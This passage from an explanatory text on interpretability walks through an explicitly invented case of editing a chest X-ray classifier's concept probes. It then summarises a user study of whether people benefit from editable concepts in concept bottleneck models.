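The following example and its results are invented. A hospital uses a classifier that estimates the probability that a chest X-ray needs urgent attention and flags the X-ray if that probability is above 0.5. The hospital can't retrain the classifier, but it has 5,000 images with labelled findings and can wait one second for each corrected answer. It chooses a probe edit and considers adding a diffusion prior trained on its unlabelled images.

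It uses 2,000 labelled images for the editing probe, 2,000 for the second probe and 1,000 for testing. Because untreated pneumothorax is rare, it adds archived cases until each of the three sets contains 100. It balances the second probe's training images so that a tube is equally common with and without a pneumothorax.

Repairing the 1,000 unedited test images changes 12 of the classifier's answers, 8 of them from right to wrong. The hospital then tries an image from one patient who has no tube and whose pneumothorax the classifier missed.

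| State | Second probe: pneumothorax | Second probe: tube | Urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Plain edit | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Same edit, repaired | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Larger edit, repaired | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Random direction, repaired | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Plain edit, rescaled | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Repaired with both findings fixed | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.74 |

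The first repair removes most of the correction. Enlarging the edit restores the pneumothorax reading, but the repaired state also indicates a tube. The classifier has learned that patients with tubes are already receiving treatment, so it doesn't flag this patient. The plain edit has a completeness of 0.90 and a selectivity of 0.94 for the tube, which gives a reliability of 0.92. For the enlarged and repaired edit, selectivity drops to 0.29 and reliability to 0.44.

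The two controls show that neither the repair alone nor a change in length explains the plain edit's effect. The hospital then enters "no tube" as a second wanted value and keeps both findings fixed while the prior changes the rest of the state. This gives the right answer with a reliability of 0.94.

On the 100 test patients with an untreated pneumothorax, the plain edit leads to the right answer for 81 and the constrained repair for 84. That difference could easily be chance, and the repair also damages some unedited answers if it runs on every image, so the hospital keeps the plain edit. If the plain edit had left the answers unchanged, as it did in the untuned X-ray networks of Laguna and colleagues, the hospital would have needed a model it could fine-tune.

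### How people use corrections

Corrections help only if people make them and make them well. Bogani, Debole and colleagues tested this with 705 non-specialists in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the other tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right on eight. The model used a plain bottleneck with six yes-or-no concepts and no repair.

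The table shows how often people gave the right answer with different kinds of support.

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of support were not statistically significant for either task. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Without them, accuracy on the birds was 86%, significantly better than with the model's answer alone. People who chose to edit may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because the same exclusion did not improve accuracy on the emails.

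The concepts were clearer in the bird task than in the email task. The bird concepts described features such as a striped chest, and the researchers had checked that each was visible in every photograph. The email concepts, such as time pressure, left more room for judgement. People changed 33% of the bird concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%.

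Because the model got most email concepts right, even a 9% rate amounts to many changes. If each recorded intervention changed a different concept, these figures imply that nearly two thirds of the changes to emails contradicted the dataset's labels, compared with about a fifth of the changes to birds. When concepts are open to interpretation, a test that enters only true values will therefore overestimate how much a correction method helps.
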